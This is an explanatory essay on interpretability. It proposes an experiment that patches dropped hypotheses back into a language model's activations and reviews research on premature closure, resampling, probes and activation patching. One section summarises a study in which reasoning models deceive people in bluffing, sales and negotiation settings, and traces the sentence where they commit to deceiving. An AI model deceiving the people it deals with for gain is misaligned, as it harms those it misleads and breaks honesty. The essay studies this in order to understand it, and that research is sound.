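# Alternative Reinstatement: Patching Dropped Hypotheses Back into a Language Model's Activations

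## What alternative reinstatement tests, and the background it needs

Alternative reinstatement is a proposed experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an output. It concerns language models (networks trained to continue text) that reason about a question with several possible answers. The experimenter takes a model that has settled on one explanation, restores the internal representation of a rival explanation while the model is still reasoning, and observes whether the model considers the rival again. The experiment investigates whether a model that ends with one explanation has lost the others or still holds them without using them.

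Searches of preprint archives and the web up to October 2026 found no published experiment under this name. The closest was *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), which reports experiments on sentences whose first reading turns out to be wrong. Most parts of the design therefore come from studies of slightly different questions, and a few are new.

Suppose a company's web service goes down, and an engineer gives a language model the logs and asks for the cause. Three explanations, or *hypotheses*, fit the evidence. A bad deployment (A) would explain the timing, since a new software version went live shortly before the failures. An expired certificate (B) would explain why encrypted connections fail. A full disk (C) would explain why one machine has stopped writing to its log. The model mentions all three, then pursues the deployment explanation for several paragraphs and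 recommends rolling the deployment back. Nobody has checked the certificate's expiry date, so B is still possible. A is the *leader*, the hypothesis the model currently favours, and B is the *alternative*, a rival that the evidence has not ruled out. C is the *third hypothesis*, which the experimenter leaves alone as a control.

The case is realistic. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six models through 48,000 simulated cloud failures and catalogued 16 recurring reasoning failures, including fixating early on one cause without exploring others.

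### Models that settle too early

Doctors call this premature closure, which means committing to a diagnosis before having enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models for it, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set built on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from its pan-African counterpart AfriMed-QA, and removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set. The prompt allowed the model to abstain if no option was right. The models still picked a wrong option on 55–81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53–82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions, depending on the model. A stricter prompt, which told the models to abstain unless highly confident, lowered the average rate of wrong choices from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most,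 but it also became less accurate on the questions that still had a correct option. In open-ended medical conversations, the five models on average gave an inappropriate answer to 30% of 861 ordinary questions and to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke one.

Those rates are high, but the behaviour is similar to what happens in the outage case, not the same. A model that picks a wrong option when the right one is missing has answered on insufficient grounds, without necessarily having dropped a competing hypothesis that it once held.

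Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, because they scored the alternatives themselves. They tested 32 models on 20 purpose-written blood-cancer cases, each with three rounds that ran from the first visit to the full laboratory findings. The model requested one piece of information per turn, and in every round it had to commit to a working diagnosis, a list of competing diagnoses and a treatment plan. Scores averaged 66.6% for the diagnosis, 58.8% for the treatment and 43.6% for the competing diagnoses, which were the weakest component for every model. Braitsch and colleagues also followed 630 pairs of a model and a case from the first round to the last. In 323 of them the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of those (65.6%) the model still had not reached a fully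 correct diagnosis by the end.

Both results need some discounting. Braitsch and colleagues themselves call the list of competing diagnoses the most subjective component, and an automated judge did the scoring. The standard for a correct diagnosis also rose from round to round, so a model that named the right family of disease throughout but missed the molecular subtype counts as one that never recovered. The 65.6% therefore probably reflects some fixation on a first idea, but part of it comes from the stricter standard.

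If models settle too early, one possible remedy is to ask them to keep more hypotheses in play. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, using short dialogues in which a later turn resolved an ambiguous request. The model maintained one, three or five hypotheses about what the user wanted. Gemini-2.5-Pro's success rate rose from 4.7% with one hypothesis to 10.7% with three and 19.1% with five, while Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 22.6% to 5.8% and then 5.0%. Lin and colleagues treat this as a supplementary result, and all six rates are well below the 43.2% that plain dialogue history, with no list of hypotheses, achieved in their main comparison of methods. Prompting for several hypotheses also left more of the outdated interpretation in the final answers (a mean score of 1.03, against 0.18 for plain history), so models can apparently list a rival hypothesis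 without weighing it.

A different task gives a similar split. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models guess the hidden rule behind three numbers by proposing more triples and being told whether they fit. The models tended to propose triples that would confirm their current guess. Instructions borrowed from human psychology raised success from 42% to 56%, averaged over the models that write out their reasoning first. One of these instructions makes the model state both the hidden rule and its opposite at every step. Under this instruction, Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 60% with its reasoning mode on, but fell from 33% to 10% with it off.

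### Why behaviour cannot tell lost from unused

Suppose the outage model recommends a rollback in all of a hundred runs. The states from which it builds its later steps may no longer carry any information about the certificate, or they may still carry it but nothing downstream uses it as a reason to check the expiry date. The transcripts could be identical word for word in both cases.

Reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is of limited help. The model may retain the certificate without mentioning it, or mention it without weighing it. In the blood-cancer study, an automated rater placed 91% of the written reasoning above a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, on a rubric that includes the handling of alternatives, but overall accuracy across the study averaged 56.3%. *Post-hoc Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) starts from earlier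 findings that on some tasks a model can answer correctly even when the experimenter removes its chain of thought or replaces it with a misleading one. At least on those tasks, the written reasoning is a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

A model's behaviour sometimes reveals information it has but doesn't use. In the *DERELAB* (2026) benchmark, new evidence weakens an earlier conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled the evidence as weakening in 95.4% of such turns, but judged the conclusion itself correctly in only 20.3%. It had the information in some form, since it had just printed the label. The benchmark can show this because it asks the model two questions. In the outage case, the second question would have to mention the certificate, and asking "Could it be the certificate?" would supply B whether or not the model had lost it.

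A reminder of that kind can greatly improve a model's answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models a prompt that assigns a word to one key, then, after some filler, assigns another word to a second key, and after more filler asks for the first word. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 of 400 such prompts correctly. When the prompt restated the right assignment near the question, it answered 399 of 400 correctly. A model that had lost the word and a model that had kept it but failed to use it would both recover this way, so Karim and colleagues had to look at the model's internal states to tell which had happened.

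### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of *layers*. At every token position there is a vector, a long list of numbers, that each layer reads and adds to. This vector is the *residual stream*. If $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, the layer's work amounts to

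$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $m$ comes from a small network that looks only at this position, and $a$ comes from *attention*, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

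For attention, each layer computes a key and a value for every token. A later token compares its own query with the earlier keys and takes in a mixture of the earlier values, with more weight on the better matches. The model stores these keys and values, called its *cached states*, to avoid recomputing them, and they do not change afterwards. When the outage model writes that the deployment is to blame, the cached states over the word "certificate", several hundred tokens back, are unchanged. B always survives in that literal sense, so "lost" has to mean that the states from which the model builds its next steps no longer carry B as a possible cause.

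A *probe* is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a quantity from a model's internal states. Karim and colleagues trained one on the final layer's residual stream in Qwen2.5-3B. On trials with 256 tokens of filler where the model gave the wrong word, the probe recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance, so the state often carried the right word even though the model did not output it. Probes can also recover concepts that a text leaves out. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), probes on the residual stream recovered concepts that the model was told to avoid, with an AUC of 0.86 (1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt has to name the concept it prohibits, and the probe may partly pick up the instruction. More generally, a successful probe shows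 that a classifier can extract the information, but the model may not use it.

An experimenter has to change a state to learn what it does. The crudest way is *steering*, which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. Steering and linear probes both rely on the premise that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of internal states. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models* (2025) lists truth, sentiment and safety among the concepts for which earlier work found such directions. But a steering vector for "certificate" would be the same in every case and would carry none of the details of this outage.

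### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces an internal state in one run, or changes it, using a state from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one state with the saved version. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the topic of a place, stays constant, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to zeroing a state out.

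For the outage the procedure would run as follows.

1. In the *donor run*, the model works on a version of the case in which it is still weighing the certificate, and the experimenter saves its states. Which version makes the best donor is a problem of its own.
2. In the *recipient run*, the model works on the original case until it has settled on the deployment. Finding that commitment point takes separate measurements.
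3. At a chosen layer and token, the experimenter overwrites the recipient's state with the donor's.
4. The model continues its reasoning from there, with no new word about certificates in its text.
5. The experimenter samples many continuations with the patch and many without it, and compares how often they end in A, B and C.

Step 5 differs from the Colosseum example, where the answer is the next token. A diagnosis comes hundreds of tokens later, so estimating how likely each verdict has become requires repeated sampling. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two answers' logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) more than any other single measure for comparing outputs. The counterpart here is the log-odds of the alternative against the leader, $\ln(P(B)/P(A))$. Suppose that without a patch, the continuations end in A 90% of the time and in B and C 5% each, which gives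 log-odds of −2.9. A patch that changes the shares to 60% A, 35% B and 5% C raises the log-odds to −0.5. But a patch that only disrupts the model, leaving 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, raises them even more, to −0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive, in which damage makes the answers more equally likely and so raises the log-odds of whichever answer was behind. Here, the rise in C from 5% to 30% shows that the second patch disrupted the model rather than specifically favouring B.

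What a patch can test depends on its direction. Moving a state from the donor, where B is still under consideration, into the recipient tests *sufficiency*, meaning whether that state is enough to bring B back. The reverse patch tests *necessity*. It overwrites a state in a run where the model is considering B with one from a run that has dropped B, to check whether B disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small logical example that the two tests can give different results. To apply their example to the outage, suppose the model reconsiders a cause only if it has both a representation of that cause and an internal signal that the diagnosis is still open. Restoring the representation alone then changes nothing, because the signal is still missing, but removing either one from a run that has both stops the reconsideration. If the model instead holds two redundant copies of B, restoring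 either copy is enough to bring B back, and removing only one has no effect. Some models do have this kind of redundancy. When an experimenter disables one attention component, a backup takes over part of its work.

Alternative reinstatement is primarily a sufficiency test, so it can mislead when B requires two states together. A patch may restore one important state and still fail to revive B because the other is missing. The LessWrong post *how to think about activation patching* raises a related difficulty: patching is much less informative when a mechanism is spread across many components than when it depends on a few. The hypothesis "The certificate may have expired" could easily be spread across many components. It therefore makes sense to start by patching the whole residual stream at a position, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise for exploratory work, and to move to single components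 only if that patch has an effect.

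## Showing that an alternative was live and then dropped

A patch can only reinstate a hypothesis that was live earlier in the run and then dropped. Before patching the recipient run, the experimenter has to show that early in the reasoning the model could still have ended with the certificate (B), that later it almost never would have, and that nothing in between gave good reason to rule B out. If B was never reachable, the patch introduces a new hypothesis. If the evidence did rule B out, dropping it was correct, and reviving it only damages sound reasoning.

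### A task with a known posterior

With real logs, it is hard to tell whether dropping an alternative was justified, because nobody knows how probable each cause was. The experimenter needs a task where they can compute the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given all the evidence. For the outage, the prompt could state that exactly one of the three causes was responsible and give frequencies from 100 earlier incidents. The numbers below are invented.

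| | Deployment (A) | Certificate (B) | Disk (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier outages with this cause | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| ...where a new version had just gone live | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| ...where encrypted connections failed | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| ...where one machine stopped writing its log | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Posterior, given all three clues | 43% | 39% | 17% |

If the clues are independent of one another once the cause is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

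$$P(h \mid e_1, e_2, e_3) \propto P(h)\,P(e_1 \mid h)\,P(e_2 \mid h)\,P(e_3 \mid h)$$

For B this is 30 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 5.4, compared with 6 for A and 2.4 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives the bottom row. The model receives all three clues before it starts to reason and cannot look anything up, so the posterior stays the same throughout its reasoning, and no valid step can take B from 39% to almost nothing.

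A matched version of the case adds a log line showing that the certificate is valid for another eleven months. This rules out B and leaves A at 71% and C at 29%. A model that stops considering the certificate in this version has eliminated it for a good reason. If the model also stops considering the certificate in the original version, where no log line rules it out, it has dropped that hypothesis.

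Batzoglou (2026), in *ReplaySCM*, builds test items on a similar principle. Each item gives the model data from a small system of on/off variables, and the model must work out the rules that produced them. For one set of items, Batzoglou searched for rival rules that also fit the data and kept adding data until the searches found none. Such a search can miss a rival, and Batzoglou does not claim that the remaining rules are unique. The outage task avoids this problem because its prompt lists every possible cause.

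Even when the posterior is known, a model whose final answers are all A may have dropped nothing. Asked for the single most probable cause, a perfect reasoner would name the deployment (A) every time, even while giving the certificate (B) a 39% probability. A late clue can help here. Suppose the record also shows that failures began exactly at midnight in 60% of certificate outages and 10% of the others, but the prompt leaves out when this outage began. Once the model has settled on A, the experimenter inserts a log line with a midnight start, which raises the posterior for B to 79% without mentioning certificates. If the model still names the deployment, it has dropped B in a way that makes its answer wrong. If it switches to B, the result is ambiguous, because the new line may have revived a hypothesis that the model had lost.

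This assumes that the model can update on evidence. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with an ideal Bayesian reasoner over several turns of evidence. Larger models did better, but even their updates matched the correct posterior only occasionally. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much better performance when models could reason at length and run code. A patching experiment needs a model whose internal states the experimenter can access, and that model will probably run without code tools. It therefore makes sense to ask the model for the three probabilities in a separate run first and discard cases that it gets badly wrong.

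The format of the evidence also matters. Presenting the frequencies in a table makes the model more likely to calculate, and a model that calculates correctly will not drop B. If the same frequencies were spread over a list of individual incidents, the model would probably commit early more often, but it would also miscount more often.

### Resampling the run

A single run has a single ending, so it cannot show how likely the other endings were along the way. *Resampling* estimates this.

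1. Generate one complete run, the *base path*.
2. Cut it after some token or sentence and keep everything before the cut as a fixed prefix.
3. Sample many continuations from that prefix, each up to a final answer.
4. Count how many end in A, B and C. These shares estimate the *outcome distribution* at the cut.
5. Move the cut and repeat, then look for the place where the shares jump.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a version that works token by token, called forking-paths analysis. At position $t$ it considers each token $w$ that the model could plausibly have written there, samples continuations after each one, and weights the results by the probability of $w$:

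$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x^*_{<t}) \; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ R\!\left(x^*_{<t},\, w,\, x^{(s)}_{>t}\right) \right]$$

Here $x^*_{<t}$ is the base path up to position $t$, $x^{(s)}_{>t}$ is a sampled continuation, and $R$ is a vector with a 1 for the final answer the continuation reaches and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the outage model has written "The most likely cause is the" and continues with "deployment" with probability 0.7 and "certificate" with probability 0.3. If 5% of the continuations after "deployment" end in B, and 80% of those after "certificate" do, then B's share at this position is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 27.5%. B's share drops to 5% once the model has written "deployment".

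Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found many such forks, some at punctuation marks. In one question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, led the outcome distribution for the first 33 tokens. At token 34 the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara, although the model had received no new evidence. This is close to what reinstatement requires in a recipient run, except that the dropped answer was the leader rather than a rival. To find such points automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far $o_t$ had moved from its starting value and fitted a statistical model that divides the resulting curve into segments at abrupt changes.

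Counts from a limited number of samples are noisy, and the noise can look like a fork. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) showed with two 8-billion-parameter models that the fluctuations are almost entirely sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. This matters most for the claim that B has become nearly unreachable. If none of 50 continuations ends in B, its true share could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 continuations with no B among them.

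Spacing the cuts too widely is also risky. With 30 samples per cut, the error near forks in *Forking Fast* rose from 0.067 with a cut every 4 tokens to 0.159 with one every 16, where 1 would mean no overlap between the estimated and true distributions. At the wider spacing, the analysis effectively missed the fork. Pooling samples from neighbouring cuts reduces the compute needed, but it did slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest forks, which are the ones an experimenter looking for a sudden drop cares about.

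The sampling settings can also make B look unreachable, because many systems discard improbable tokens before choosing one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, had two models answer yes-or-no questions about a record in their prompt. The sampler left the false answer selectable in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B, so the rate of false answers in all other cases was necessarily zero. Continuations for the outage case should therefore come from the model's full distribution.

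### The study of deceptive commitment

In the largest application of resampling to commitment, *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) asked at which sentence a reasoning model becomes committed to deceiving someone. They built five settings in which the model benefits from deception but is not instructed to deceive: a card game with bluffing, a guide who earns more when an explorer takes a longer route through a maze, an adviser on commission, a used-car seller, and a job candidate negotiating an offer. The experimenters know the full state of the world in each setting, so a program can label the outcome. For instance, a claim about the cards is deceptive if it does not match the cards played.

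From the same starting state they sampled until they had one honest and one deceptive run. They then fixed the run up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If $d_k$ is the share of deceptive endings among the continuations of the first $k$ sentences, the effect of fixing sentence $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = d_k - d_{k-1}$$

A sentence with $\Delta_k > 0.3$ is a *deceptive commitment juncture*, and one with $\Delta_k < -0.3$ is an honest commitment juncture. With 50 continuations per prefix, 0.3 is about three standard errors in the worst case. To save samples, Merrill and Srivastava tested only about 14 or 15 prefixes per run. They used a binary search to find roughly where deception became more likely than not, then made further cuts to narrow down the largest jump.

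The results cover 100,000 runs from four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The share of deceptive runs with a deceptive juncture ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B. On average the juncture came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. A majority of human readers judged that the run would end in deception in 26.1% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the juncture, and in 78.7% when it included the juncture sentence.

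For three of the four models, then, most deceptive runs had no single sentence that sharply raised the probability of deception. The probability may have risen gradually over several sentences or been high from the start. An experimenter studying the outage case should expect the same and plan for runs in which B fades gradually, with no sharp commitment point to patch after.

The threshold doesn't carry over unchanged either. A hypothesis that starts at 30% of outcomes can never fall by more than 0.3, so under this rule the certificate could vanish in one sentence without counting. With 300 continuations per prefix, three standard errors come to about 0.12, which is a more suitable threshold. Selecting the largest jump also somewhat exaggerates its size, so the size needs a second estimate from fresh samples.

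Merrill and Srivastava also patched their models' *attention heads*, the separate units within each layer's attention, at the junctures. For each juncture, they had a deceptive sentence and an honest one that the model had written after the same prefix, and they replaced the activations of selected heads in the deceptive version with those from the honest one. They chose the heads using only the card game and needed between 8 and 128 of them, at most 8.3% of a model's heads. The patch reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card games and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four settings. Patching random heads typically reduced it by less than 15%, though by about 27% for GPT-OSS-20B. Activations from unrelated deceptive runs also had less effect than those from the honest sentence, which suggests that the honest content mattered and not just the disturbance.

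This is a useful precedent for using resampling to find where to patch. It is weaker evidence that a patch could restore an alternative after commitment, because Merrill and Srivastava intervened on the sentence in which the commitment forms and measured the probability of that sentence, not the outcome of the run. In a smaller test that did measure outcomes, steering the first 50 tokens after the prefix lowered the deception rate of R1-Distill Qwen-7B from 63.0% to 51.9%.

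### Cheaper measures of commitment

Resampling uses a lot of compute. Generating 300 continuations of 500 tokens each for every sentence in a 60-sentence run takes nine million tokens. Several methods that need less compute can narrow down where to look, but each measures something slightly different.

One shortcut is to interrupt the model and make it answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They compared the forced answers with probes that predict the final answer from internal states, and with a second language model that sees only the written reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the second model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level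 science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. The successful probes pooled information from all the reasoning up to that point, while probes that read a single token stayed near chance throughout.

These results matter for choosing a task. In 215 of 522 MMLU runs by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability at every step. If the probe is right, those runs never had a live alternative to drop. An outage whose cause is obvious from the first log line would be useless for testing reinstatement for the same reason.

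Even this interruption is avoidable if the possible answers are known in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculate how probable the model finds each complete answer at every point before it writes one. For the outage, the score would be

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{"the certificate expired"} \mid x_{\le t}) - \log P(\text{"the deployment failed"} \mid x_{\le t})$$

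with similar phrasings of each answer added together. Zhang and colleagues count the model as committed from the first point at which it favours its eventual answer by a margin of at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and never switches again. In short arithmetic tasks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this happened on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. The measure follows the answer that the model will give, right or wrong. In one task the model was correct only 84% of the time, but the favoured answer just before the verdict always matched the verdict. The score also depends on the wording, since a longer phrase usually gets a lower probability, so the phrasings for A and B should be as alike as possible.

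Zhang and colleagues also point out that resampling is informative only if the continuations contain some randomness. If the software always picks the most probable token, continuing from any point in the run reproduces the rest of it exactly, so every continuation ends in the same answer and the model appears committed to it from the first word.

Forced choices can also trace how a preference changes during reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal. At up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions, they measured which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer immediately. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move stays the same. The model committed about halfway through its reasoning (median 0.49), after an average of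 6.0 switches. It committed before first mentioning a move as a candidate in only 37.0% of decisions, so in most cases it was still changing its preference after naming options. The model stated an explicit conclusion in 753 decisions, and in 99.87% of these its preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier.

In the outage case, then, "The cause is the deployment" is probably a poor marker of where the model committed. High confidence is also an imperfect marker, because when the model gave its eventual move more than 90%, its preference still had an 8.9% chance of switching at least once more. Okcu and colleagues also inserted one sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct. Even where the eventual move stood at 95% or more, this changed the forced choice in 62.5% of cases. Replacing the internal states of the last 12 tokens with states from another decision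 had a much smaller effect, producing the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Since inserted text could still change the model's choice, "unreachable" can only mean unreachable by the model's own continuations.

Comparing repeated runs avoids forcing an answer. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) treats an agent as committed when its internal states at a fixed step look alike across runs on the same question. For Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, similarity at the fourth step predicted how consistently the agent behaved afterwards, though only moderately (an absolute correlation of 0.35). It did not distinguish runs that settled on a right answer from runs that settled on a wrong one. This measure could flag outage cases in which the model settles early, but it cannot show whether B was among the explanations the model dropped.

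For reinstatement, it makes sense to first use forced answers or answer scores to find a likely stretch of reasoning, then resample densely within it. Of these methods, only resampling estimates how the run would have continued without intervention. A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to answer immediately, but a model that would say "deployment" at that point may still have been about to check the certificate.

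### What different endings say about a single run

Suppose resampling works as hoped, and 30 of 100 continuations from an early prefix end in the certificate hypothesis and 65 in the deployment hypothesis. We still can't conclude from this split that the model was weighing both at that point.

Shkolnikov illustrates the problem with a guessing game. The model must secretly choose one of ten numbered options, reply only "DONE", and later reveal its choice. Over many runs, the answers spread across the ten options. But every run contains exactly the same text up to the final question, and a model's internal state depends only on its text. Every run is therefore in the same state, so no run can have held a secret 7 while another held a secret 3. The answers differ because the software samples them. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating such an answer as a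 report of an earlier choice. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep a choice that had already been made.

The 100 continuations of the outage run are in the same position. They all start from one prefix and therefore from one internal state. That state may represent both causes, with more weight on the deployment. It may equally represent neither as a candidate, and the next few sampled words may determine which one the model pursues. For example, the model might go on to the deployment after writing "Looking at the timing" and to the certificate after writing "Looking at the errors". Both possibilities are consistent with the 65 to 30 split in outcomes. Forks at punctuation marks, like those in GPT-3.5, make the second possibility realistic.

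The argument rules out runs making different choices while their texts are still identical, but it does not show that their shared state contains no alternatives. Experiments on garden-path sentences indicate that a model can hold two readings of one sentence at once. Diagnosing this requires evidence about the model's internal states, which the spread of endings cannot provide.

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which also reports that steering works better before commitment than after it, offers a partial way to get such evidence. Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution of Llama-3.2 3B from its internal state at a single token, on ten algebra problems. The average error was 0.11, where 0 is a perfect prediction and always betting on the most common answer scores 0.85. They then trained the same kind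 of probe on the states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read Llama's text, and the error was 0.19. Most of what the first probe picked up could therefore be inferred from the text, and only the remaining difference points to something specific to Llama's own state.

The same comparison would work for the outage. A probe for "the certificate is still a possible cause", trained on other incidents, should do better on the diagnosing model's states than on those of a second model reading the same transcript. If it doesn't, the experimenter can say that the certificate hypothesis was reachable at the early prefix, but not that the model was representing it there. This affects the choice of donor, because a state from that prefix may not contain the hypothesis to be transplanted.

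## Where a dropped alternative can be lost inside the model

Resampling can show at which sentence the certificate (B) became nearly unreachable, but not what happened to B inside the model. A transformer passes information up through the layers at each token and forward along the text, when later tokens read the cached states of earlier ones. A hypothesis can be lost at several points along these two routes.

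1. The model never formed B as a candidate cause in this run, even if it wrote the word "certificate".
2. The model formed B in its middle layers, and later layers at the same token suppressed it.
3. B survives in the cached states of earlier tokens, but later tokens do not read it.
4. Later tokens read B, but something else outweighs it, possibly the model's own written conclusion.
5. B was a live option for the next word, the sampler picked another word, and the model built everything afterwards on that word.

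Several of these can happen in one run, and they need different patches. The evidence on them comes from arithmetic and logic puzzles, forbidden words, and sentences that mislead the reader, all of which are simpler than a diagnosis.

### The model never formed the hypothesis

The outage model mentions all three causes, but it may not have formed B. A model can write "certificate" in an opening list without internally representing the certificate as a possible cause of this outage.

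The model has to hold two candidates at once to form B while A leads. Much of the research on whether models do this concerns *latent reasoning*, in which a model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of writing words. A written step usually has to name one cause, but a vector could in principle represent several. Researchers call this *superposition* and disagree about how often it happens.

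The most favourable results come from *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026). Deng and colleagues trained models to reason in vectors that are weighted mixtures of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 55.8% correct on four sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 53.8% for the same model trained to write out its reasoning. The latent reasoning was also about five and a half times shorter than the written reasoning. To look for parallel reasoning, they wrote several alternative chains of calculation for each problem and measured how the probabilities in the latent steps were spread across them. On average, the probability was spread over three to four chains, and the second most likely chain had more than 0.6 times the probability of the first.

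These chains are different ways of working out the same problem, not rival answers to it. In Deng and colleagues' example, some chains share whole steps, so a latent step representing a shared calculation would count as support for more than one chain. They devised the measure themselves, and it describes probabilities without testing whether the model uses the less likely chains.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, ran such a test on a different method, Coconut, which feeds the model's last hidden state back in as its next input. The task was a logic puzzle in which the model uses statements such as "every dax is a wug" to decide which of two categories Rex belongs to. They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the latent steps then lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer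 also dominated the readout from the first step, which suggests that these models found the answer while reading the question and then copied it through the remaining steps.

Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzle behaved differently. Without its latent steps, a two-layer model dropped from 94.5% to 13.8%. Its intermediate steps gave most weight to the correct next item in the chain but substantial weight to wrong neighbours, as one would expect from a model that keeps several paths open. Width mattered more than depth here. With about 15 million parameters each, a wide two-layer model reached 96.0% and a narrow twelve-layer model reached 72.4%.

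There is also some evidence for a middle position, in which a model's output commits early while its states still carry the rival. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, on yes-or-no questions. They kept only questions on which repeated runs gave both answers, and at each latent step they measured the support for "yes" and for "no" in two ways. One scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, and the other put the latent state into a separate probing prompt. Their superposition score is the smaller of the two probabilities:

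$$SS(t) = \min\left(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\right)$$

In the usual answer format, the score was low from the start because one answer already dominated. In the probing prompt, it stayed much higher until it dropped at the last step. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model committing to an answer early in its output but late in its representation. But the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the two probabilities are equal, which could also happen if the probing prompt extracted nothing useful from the state. A third answer that should get no support would help distinguish these cases. Yes-or-no questions don't have one, but in the outage task the disk (C) can serve as that check.

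These results don't directly contradict each other, because the training methods and tasks differ. Together they suggest that a network can learn to hold several candidates when its training rewards it, but pretrained models often do the task without holding them. The outage model writes its reasoning in words and wasn't trained to hold several candidates. It therefore seems quite possible that it listed B in its text but never represented it internally as a candidate. An experimenter should rule this out with a probe before interpreting a failed patch.

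### Later layers suppressed it

A model may form a candidate in its intermediate layers and drop it before producing the next word. Some of the clearest evidence comes from instructions not to use a particular word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions that each had one natural single-word answer, such as what the capital of France is, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The more probable the word was without the instruction, the more often the model used it when told not to, from 5% of samples when that probability was below 0.2 to 44% when it was at least 0.8.

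Rana followed the word through the network with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion into word probabilities to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The forbidden word had almost no probability in any condition up to layer 21, then began to rise at layer 22. Its probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model went on to obey the instruction, but kept rising when the model disobeyed. For the words with the highest starting probability, the final value was 0.22 in the cases where the model obeyed and 0.86 in the cases where it disobeyed. Without the instruction, the final value had been about 0.93 for both groups.

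One would look for this rise and fall in the outage model just after it has written "The most likely cause is the". If "certificate" gains probability in the middle layers and loses it near the top, the model formed B at that token but didn't carry it into the output.

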